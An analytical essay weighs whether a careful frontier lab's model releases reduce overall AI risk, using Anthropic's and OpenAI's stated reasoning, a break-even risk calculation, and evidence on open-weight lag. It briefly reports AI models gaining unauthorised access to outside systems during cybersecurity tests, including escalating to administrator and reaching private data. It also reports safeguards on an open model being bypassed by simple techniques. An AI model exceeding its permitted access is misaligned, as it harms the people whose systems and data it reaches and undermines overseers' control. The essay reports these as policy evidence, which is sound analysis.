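# Does Releasing Safer AI Models from a Leading Lab Reduce Overall Risk?

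## What does the argument for releasing claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The heads of all three have warned that AI could threaten human survival, but their companies still build and sell it. They justify this partly by arguing that someone will build it anyway, and that the world is safer with cautious developers in the lead than with careless ones. Critics respond that every release by a leading lab, however cautious, pushes the others to go faster and makes risky products look normal.

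Building a model and releasing it are separate steps. A developer builds a model by training it on text and other data, which takes a very large amount of computation, and then adjusting it until it follows instructions. The developer can keep the finished model for research or for internal work such as writing code. Releasing it means giving people outside the company access. They may use the model through an app or an interface for programmers (an API), or download its trained parameters, in which case the model is called open-weight.

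A model is steerable if it reliably follows the instructions and limits that its developer or user sets. Anthropic's strategy essay, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), uses chess to illustrate why models may get harder to steer as they improve: a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting access, and protecting its parameters from theft.

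The harms fall roughly into misuse, where people use a model for bad ends, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Steerability helps mainly against misalignment, because a model that obeys its users will also obey malicious ones unless the developer's limits hold. Some cases fit neither label well. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, changed system settings and reached a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

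A careful lab is a leading developer that takes, or says it takes, more precautions than its rivals. Whether Anthropic or any other developer deserves the label is debatable.

### The premises

Anthropic has argued more openly than other developers for taking part in AI development. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, gives the shortest version of the argument. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, it is better to have developers who put safety first among the leaders than to "cede that ground" to others who care less about it. To justify releasing models as well as building them, the argument needs six premises.

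1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any single lab does.
2. A lab must work at the frontier in order to study the most dangerous systems and to influence how others build them.
3. Staying at the frontier takes revenue, and revenue takes releases.
4. The careful lab's models are safer than the models they displace.
5. Other developers copy the careful lab's standards.
6. The lab's presence speeds up the whole field, but the harm from the speed-up is smaller than these gains.

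In 2023, Anthropic based its case for inevitability on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. The computation used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. Anthropic added that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". The growth trend is good evidence about what happens if the large developers keep spending, but weaker evidence about what happens if one of them stops, because the growth results from the decisions of a few companies, including Anthropic. The premise has to be about what would happen without the lab, and the trend alone cannot establish that.

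Anthropic gave four reasons why it needed to work at the frontier. First, the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers against written principles. Third, researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic also argued that buying access to somebody else's model would not be enough, because researchers need access to a model's internals to trace how it computes its answers or to retrain it. These reasons support having a frontier model, but they don't by themselves justify selling it.

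Anthropic also acknowledged "a difficult trade-off". It had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. To limit the acceleration, it said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met. That idea grew into its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since weakened.

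Askell and Carlsmith write in the constitution that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence on policy and industry norms. But the pursuit of revenue can also work against safety. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its success depended in large part on developing the best frontier models. As Mills reported, it also warned that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives Anthropic some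 legal room to put safety first, but the company decides how much weight each consideration gets. The revenue premise therefore holds only if the money from releases improves safety more than the pursuit of that money harms it.

The two documents offer much less on whether the released models are safer and whether competitors copy safety standards. Askell and Carlsmith describe each Claude model as Anthropic's best attempt at a safe and beneficial model. This is a claim about effort, and it doesn't compare Claude with the models customers would otherwise use. Anthropic hoped to "find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems", but didn't explain why competitors would adopt them.

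In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work. He also objected that it did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, all of whom he thought would face enormous pressure to accelerate. His complaint is slightly too strong, because Anthropic did warn that rapid progress could set off competitive races and lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. But it presented such races as a hazard of AI progress in general, and did not discuss how much its own entry would add to them. Matuschak also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, who thought the whole plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leadership. Habryka wrote that without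 that trust, founding the company amounted to "adding another player to an AI arms race".

### The same reasoning at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had argued along these lines eight years earlier. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman gives no argument for his premises that AI is inevitable and that one builder is better than another.

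The need for money became part of the argument in 2017. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever listed what the organisation needed in order to be "in the business of building safe AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year, increase its specialised training chips from 600 to 5,000, and grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, all of which would require large amounts of capital. Within days Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that OpenAI should become a for-profit company from 2018. OpenAI chose these emails to show that Musk, too, had wanted a for-profit, so the selection is partial, but they do record the reasoning at the time. They also reveal a gap in the revenue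 premise, because Sutskever asked for capital, which can come from investors well before it comes from customers.

OpenAI made the point about influence a policy in its Charter, which Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* dates to 2018. OpenAI said there that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would be insufficient. It also made a promise that has no equivalent in Anthropic's two documents. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

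In 2015, Google was the developer to get ahead of. By 2023, OpenAI was one of the companies that Anthropic did not want to leave the frontier to, and some of Anthropic's founding team had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. This repetition does not refute the argument, since each entrant may have been right about the developers already there. But the argument sets no limit on the number of entrants, because any group that believes it is more careful than the incumbents can use it. Each group that acts on it also adds a competitor for the next group.

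### What refusing could mean

The case for releasing depends on what release is compared with, and looks strongest when the alternative is that the careful lab disappears. But a lab can hold back in several ways that give up much less than disappearing would.

A lab could decline to build frontier models. It would then lose most of the research benefits that Anthropic listed, and would have to study open-weight models or whatever models other developers let it access. Its influence would have to come through advocacy, published research and advice to governments.

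A leading lab could build frontier models and withhold them. Anthropic did this once with the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and decided to use for safety research before offering it to the public. A lab that withholds its models keeps nearly all the research benefits but gives up sales and whatever influence it gets from having customers. Withholding also does not remove all danger. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in tests, with no customer involved, and a thief can steal an unreleased model. In November 2015, according to emails that OpenAI published, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

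Or a lab could sell models but stay behind the frontier, releasing only what adds little to the abilities already on the market. Anthropic's eventual release of Claude was somewhat like this, since the company said it began deploying the model once the gap to the best public systems was smaller. Such a lab earns some revenue and gives its rivals less to catch up with. Anthropic's stated worry was about researchers stuck "far behind the frontier", which applies less to a lag of a few months than to one of several years. A lab can also train at the frontier and lag only in what it releases.

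All of these are forms of unilateral restraint, in which one developer holds back whatever the others do. A number of essays in 2026 discuss a slowdown that several developers agree on. In that case, rivals are no longer assumed to carry on regardless, which changes the comparison between releasing and holding back. Askell and Carlsmith concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but they defend Anthropic's choice as the better one in a world without that coordination.

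### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation shows how large the gains have to be, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. A commenter in an online debate about Anthropic imagined an employee who puts the chance of disaster at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and at 30% if another company does. Suppose that a single system decides the outcome, and that the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of building it if it takes part. The overall risk is then one third of 15% plus two thirds of 30%, or 25%. If the lab stays out, a rival builds the system and the risk is 30%.

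So far, taking part lowers the total risk by five percentage points. But another strong competitor leaves every developer, including the careful lab, less time for testing and safety research. If that raises everyone's risk by a fifth, the careful lab's risk goes from 15% to 18%, the rivals' goes from 30% to 36%, and the total is back at 30%. With these inputs, the argument fails if the lab's presence raises everyone's risk by more than a fifth.

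In general, let *p* be the lab's chance of building the decisive system, *c* the risk if it does, *r* the risk if a rival does, *k* the fraction by which copying the lab's standards cuts the rivals' risk, and *s* the fraction by which the lab's presence raises everyone's risk. Taking part lowers overall risk only if

(1 + *s*) × [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *k*) × *r*] < *r*.

The largest *s* that the argument can survive is very sensitive to the other inputs:

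| Assumption (others as in the first row) | Risk if the lab abstains | Risk if it takes part, before any speed-up | Break-even rise in everyone's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-three chance; 15% against 30% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Copying cuts rivals' risk by a tenth | 30% | 23% | about 30% |
| The careful lab's own figure is really 25% | 30% | 28.3% | about 6% |
| Both of the changes above | 30% | 26.3% | about 14% |
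| The lab has only a one-in-ten chance | 30% | 28.5% | about 5% |
| The lab takes its third from a rival with a 20% risk | 26.7% | 25% | about 7% |

Copying matters a great deal because it affects the two thirds of cases in which somebody else builds the system. The argument is weakened even more if the lab overestimates its own safety. If the lab's true risk is 25% and it believes the risk is 15%, it will think release is worthwhile even if that raises everyone's risk by up to a fifth, when the correct limit is about a seventeenth. The last row shows that the gain also depends on which developer the careful lab displaces. If its customers and researchers would otherwise have gone to the next most careful developer, the gain is much smaller than a comparison with the average rival suggests.

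Precautions take time, so the steps that lower the lab's own risk may also lower its chance of getting there first. The table doesn't account for this. If the precautions cut that chance from a third to a fifth, the overall risk is 27% before any speed-up, and the break-even point falls to about 11%.

How much a one-fifth safety margin matters depends on how much losing preparation time raises risk. If each lost year raised everyone's risk by a tenth, a lab that brought the decisive system forward by two years would use up the whole margin. This calculation assumes the size of that effect, while formal models of AI races are designed to derive it from the number of competitors and the distance between them.

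The inputs to the argument depend on which of three scenarios described by Anthropic is true. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely enough to prevent catastrophic failures. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can avert it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than people are. In the pessimistic scenario, the careful lab's figure rises towards its rivals', the break-even point approaches zero, and almost any speed-up makes matters worse. In the optimistic scenario, both figures are small and, as Anthropic noted, much less depends on what it does. The argument therefore matters most in the intermediate scenario. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, and that signs of it might be "sudden and hard to spot". That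 advice is hard to reconcile with relying on an argument that holds only if the pessimistic scenario is false.

The assumption that there is a single decisive system favours the careful lab, because it means that whenever the lab builds that system, a riskier one does not get built. If instead both the lab and a rival build dangerous systems, and either can independently cause the disaster, the lab's 15% risk comes on top of the rival's 30%. The combined risk is then 1 − (0.85 × 0.70), or 40.5%. Anthropic's phrase "ceding ground" fits a contest over fixed territory, and AI development is not obviously one. If several labs build such systems but the earliest has an outsized influence on first uses, expectations and regulation, then a careful lab that gets there first would displace some of the risk from rivals, but not all of it.

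A more important problem for the question of release is that the calculation compares taking part with abstaining. A lab that builds models but withholds them still has some chance of producing the decisive system. Suppose the lost revenue cuts that chance from a third to a sixth. The overall risk is then 27.5%, against 25% with releases, so releasing is worthwhile only if it raises everyone's risk by less than a tenth. This is half the increase that the comparison with abstaining seemed to allow. The allowable increase is smaller still if investors would fund the research anyway, and it falls to zero with full funding and no copying.

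The sum also counts only one outcome. It omits the everyday benefits of released models and the smaller harms from misuse, and it doesn't address whether a lower total would make it right to impose a 25% risk on people who never agreed to it. The result depends on the lab's own risk and the effect of its presence on others. The lab estimates both figures itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

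## If a careful lab holds back, do others fill the gap?

The break-even calculation assumed that if the careful lab stays out, a rival will build the decisive system just as soon. Anthropic's phrase about ceding ground rests on the same assumption. The record provides fairly good evidence that someone else will build what the lab declines to build, but much weaker evidence that they will build it by the same date.

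### What would move to rivals, and how quickly

When a frontier lab holds back, the resources that reach its rivals depend on what it gives up. If it keeps building models but stops selling them, it loses customers but keeps its chips. If it stops building models, nearly all of its customers, researchers, investors and chips become available to others.

Customers would move first. A programmer who uses a model through an API can often switch supplier within days, although a company that has tested its products around one model may need months. In Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, Nathan Lambert writes that many people still pay for the most intelligent closed model, while open-weight models offer large savings once they can do a given task. He counts only four substantial suppliers of closed models, so buyers who want the best would have about three alternatives, while those with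 simpler needs would have more. In the newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation, and suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. If so, rivals that take on a lab's former customers would gain training data as well as revenue. But work that only the withdrawn model could do would have to wait until another model could do it.

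Researchers take longer to move, and fewer of them would end up at competitors. People who joined a lab for its safety work might prefer a university, a government institute or a non-profit. Those who want to see their work in use have a reason to leave a lab that withholds its models, and some start new companies. A lab that withholds its models cannot stop departing researchers from taking their know-how with them.

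Investors can switch to a rival at the next funding round, but a lab that holds back a model does not necessarily lose them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its best language model. Anthropic announced a $580 million round in April 2022, almost a year before it put Claude on general sale. But investors in both companies could expect products later. A lab that promised never to sell anything would probably find it much harder to raise the money that frontier training now requires.

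Chips are the most replaceable of the four, because a cloud company can rent the same machines to someone else. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Suppose that a lab with a fifth of the field's chips closes, that rivals get all of them, and that the total stock grows at that rate. The rivals then have 25% more chips, which ordinary growth would have given them in about three months anyway. Most of the gain would probably go to American companies, since Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models, would get much less.

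### Three labs that waited

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Others built similar models before November. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy of the full model, then talked to OpenAI and decided not to publish it. In August, two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy that had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The chipmaker Nvidia reported that same month that it had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.

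So the staged release delayed public access to a full-size equivalent by about six months. OpenAI and its research partners used the time to study misuse and to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the versions already out. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell at the time. But it had also published a paper describing the model's design and how it collected the training text, which gave imitators a method to follow. GPT-2 is therefore a test of withholding a model while publishing the method. Leahy's decision is also slight evidence that someone able to fill a gap can sometimes be persuaded not to.

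Google held back for longer. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but it offered no public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. Facebook published a rival called BlenderBot three months later, and its human testers preferred it to Meena. Yet no chatbot of this kind reached a mass audience until OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two and a half years later. In the meantime, Google announced a successor to Meena, LaMDA, in May 2021, but waited until August 2022 to start letting small groups of the public try it. By then Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two engineers who had worked on Google's chatbots, had left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

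The long wait after BlenderBot is the best historical evidence that others don't quickly fill the gap when a careful lab holds back, although safety was only part of the reason for the wait. Google also had a search business and a reputation to protect, and early chatbots were not very good. Competitors seem to have lacked proof that the public badly wanted such a product until ChatGPT provided it.

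Waiting was expensive for Google in the short run. In February 2023 it announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. After an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back. But Google later recovered. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of model ability, against 169 for the two leaders. Google could pay for its recovery out of advertising revenue, which a young company such as Anthropic did not have.

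Anthropic held back the first Claude starting in spring 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the underlying model had finished training in early 2022. A rival therefore already had a comparable system when Anthropic chose to wait, so Anthropic gained at most the half-year or so before OpenAI released its own. It may not have gained even that, because nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT did.

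A lab that withholds a model may still put pressure on its competitors if they know about it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly after rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic's unreleased model helped prompt the kind of release that Anthropic had refrained from making.

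Anthropic lost the chance to be first by delaying Claude's release. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, while Claude did not go on general sale until March 2023. But by December 2026 Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model on the index that Sebastian Raschka uses to compare open and closed models. A delay of less than a year, when the market barely existed, did not stop Anthropic from competing for the lead. The same delay might do more damage now, when customers already have several strong products to choose from.

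### How close the followers are now

The nearest replacement for a leading lab's model is usually another leading lab's model. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic released five versions of its flagship model, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7. Each time, an OpenAI or Google model that was already available or came out the same day scored higher, although the margins of error overlap. If Anthropic had withheld all five and the others had kept to their schedules, the highest score among publicly available models would have been the same throughout.

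Events in April 2026 support the same conclusion. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it scored 162 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI is very unlikely to have matched it so closely in so little time by copying it, and the two companies had been making similar progress in parallel.

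Open-weight models are further behind, and their lag matters for a different reason, because nobody can control who uses a model once its developer publishes the parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model appearing. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

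These numbers therefore depend on the date of measurement. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, then drops. Raschka's figures for lag at release have no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate uses the same idea on narrower tests. Its index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162. Those two models came out roughly six to seven months before mid-October, which gives the estimated lag. By then, the best closed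 model had reached 171. The estimate is only modestly precise, since Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on how the lag is measured. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average general lag at four months when it counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better, and at six months when it required the open model to score strictly higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimates a lag of about 4.4 months.

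Public tests may understate how far other developers lag, because those developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found the gap broadly unchanged. None of these estimates exceeds ten months, so a lab that releases nothing can expect a model comparable to its current one to be available for download within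 a year, as long as other developers carry on as before.

### Why the lag does not show what would happen without a leader

That condition is serious because all of these measurements come from a period in which the leaders kept releasing models. Other labs may have progressed faster because of those releases, so the gap between them and the leaders does not show how fast they would progress on their own.

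A leading lab's releases help its followers in several ways. A release proves that a capability is possible, which saves rivals from spending money on dead ends. It also lets them study how the model behaves and train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Successful products show investors what kinds of AI can make money. If the leader stopped releasing models, followers would lose some of this help and might slow down.

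If Anthropic held back, how much the developers behind it slowed down would depend on what limits them. They have far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai's name in China) combined. Companies with so little computing power have presumably stayed within months of the frontier partly by learning from those ahead of them. Lambert's account of Kimi K3 in Interconnects suggests that they can also do a good deal themselves. Lambert attributes the model's strength to good execution in well-known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. A developer working from known methods does not need a new Anthropic release every few months to keep improving, though it may need one to learn which new direction is worth trying.

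Losing the leader could also speed followers up, since they would gain some of its customers and staff and would find it easier to raise money with less competition. The lag after a leader withdraws could therefore be longer or shorter than the measured lag. The measured lag also starts on the day a closed model becomes public, and as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The published figures may therefore understate how far a leader that withholds its models is ahead of open-weight developers.

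The argument about shelter is weaker for the other leading labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have large research budgets and have repeatedly reached similar levels of capability within weeks of each other. If one withdrew, the other two could still learn from and compete with each other. The field would lose its leader only if several companies held back at once, which did not happen in any of the three historical cases.

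### What a delay of months is worth

Even if other labs would eventually build a similar model, a careful lab that holds back may delay it, and the delay matters if people can use the extra time, as they can in cybersecurity. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

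Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 offered similar exploit-building skills to anyone. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing both that its restraint was useful and that its rival is careless. Even so, the case supports the limited conclusion that defenders benefited from the months before other companies filled the gap.

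Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders who distribute fixes slowly may waste much of their head start, or even show attackers where to look. They also cannot regain the head start once an open model ends it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them after release.

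A delay helps with misalignment if it postpones systems that might escape human control and safety researchers make progress in the meantime. Withholding a finished model from the public does not necessarily postpone those systems, because its developer and rivals can keep building. GPT-2's staged release delayed public access to one model by months, but Nvidia trained a larger one before the release was complete.

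Suppose that postponing a release cuts the lab's chance of building the decisive system from a third to 30%, which raises the overall risk from 25% to 25.5%. If each lost year of preparation raises everyone's risk by a tenth, the postponement reduces overall risk only if it delays the decisive system by more than about two and a half months.

A lab well ahead of its rivals might achieve such a delay on its own, at least if they do not know what it has, but a lab level with two others probably cannot. It would bear the disadvantages of waiting while its rivals released equivalent models on schedule, as they could have done with every Opus model between May 2025 and April 2026.

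## Do a careful lab's releases speed up its rivals?

If a careful lab's releases help its rivals keep up, the lab is partly responsible for the competition it cites as its reason for taking part. In the break-even calculation, this effect is the rise in everyone's risk.

A lab can speed up other developers by showing that something works, provoking them, drawing money into the field, spreading know-how and staff, giving them outputs to train on, and building AI that does AI research. Some of these effects can occur even if the lab never sells anything.

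### Proof and provocation

Competitors can see from a successful model where to spend their money. OpenAI described GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model, in May 2020 and began offering access in June. Within two years, Huawei, DeepMind, and Google had trained larger models, as had Nvidia and Microsoft together. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that DeepMind put more resources into language models after GPT-3, while Meta's leaders turned down researchers who asked for the same.

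A lab can pass on this kind of information while keeping its method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users but published charts showing that accuracy rose as the model spent longer thinking. DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November and released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Four months is very fast, but DeepSeek had already published work in February 2024 on improving a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Anthropic followed by adding extended reasoning to Claude in February 2025.

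Anthropic led with Claude Code, a programming agent that runs in the command line, which it previewed that same month. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. Both companies had worked on AI for programming for years, so the order of the launches does not show how much Anthropic sped them up.

The response to ChatGPT is easier to interpret because Google already had a comparable chatbot, so it learned little from ChatGPT about what was technically possible. But Google now had more to lose by waiting. In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later the newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than twenty new AI products during 2023, had created a fast track for its ethics reviews, and intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google had held its chatbots back for nearly three years,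 but it announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI research groups.

This is strong evidence that a release can change a rival's behaviour. But ChatGPT was an exceptional product, and most new models only slightly improve on what customers can already buy. A rival already working as fast as it can has little room to speed up in response to another small improvement.

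Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to predict how the launch would affect "acceleration risk", which the *GPT-4 System Card* defines as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward advanced AI. OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect indicators of that risk. They predicted that either delaying the launch another six months or publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. OpenAI added that quiet publicity may achieve little when a new capability is easy for the public to use. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mostly by raising demand for competing products there.

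OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because of this concern, and did not explain why it rejected a further six. The forecasts show that a leading developer took the effect seriously and had reason to think delay would help. They don't show how much it would have helped, because OpenAI gave only the direction of the predicted effects. OpenAI also called its forecasting methods experimental.

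A rival's earlier release is also not always more dangerous. A company that cuts safety tests to launch three months sooner raises the risk directly and could set a precedent for later models, while one that cuts work on the user interface mostly ends up with a worse product. A company may also release a finished model it had been holding back, which brings forward misuse but not necessarily the next, more capable system.

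### Money

Revenue from released models pays for more computing and persuades investors that the next model will make money too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold during 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose.

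Anthropic has used this growth to place very large orders for computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its share sale, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

The effect on rivals is much harder to judge. Some of Anthropic's customers and investors would otherwise have given their money to OpenAI or Google. Chips are also scarce in the short run, so a lab that buys many leaves fewer for others and probably raises the price. This effect may reverse over several years, because large orders encourage suppliers to build more factories and power stations, whose output other developers can buy. Todd's figures suggest that Anthropic did not grow mainly by taking OpenAI's existing revenue, since OpenAI's revenue kept multiplying, but OpenAI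 might have grown even faster without Anthropic.

### Know-how, staff and the dispute over human feedback

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Four of the researchers, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Other companies could use the paper to estimate how much a larger budget would improve a model. In 2022 DeepMind built on the paper and found that developers had been training models on too little data for the models' size.

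Departing staff also spread the same idea. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, brought a memo in favor of scaling up language models and circulated it there. Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing research that makes models more capable prevents some of this spread of ideas. But it still shares some tools. In November 2024 it published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside data and software, and OpenAI adopted it four months later.

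The longest-running argument about shared know-how concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, published an influential version in June 2017 with colleagues there and at DeepMind. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write as a formula.

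OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT came out of the same research. Safety researchers had developed the technique to make models steerable, but it also made them much easier to sell.

Christiano defended the research in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw it as a necessary first step towards harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they cannot assess alone. He thought its commercial effect had been small, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He argued that others would have developed the technique anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have left people underestimating what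 existing models could do, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt. He did not claim that all further work on RLHF would be good for safety.

Critics reply that ChatGPT set off the investment boom and would have been much less usable without this training. They argue that even a few months' delay would have been valuable because safety research was so far behind. Some add that the method mainly corrects faults that human raters can see, which makes a model look safer than it is.

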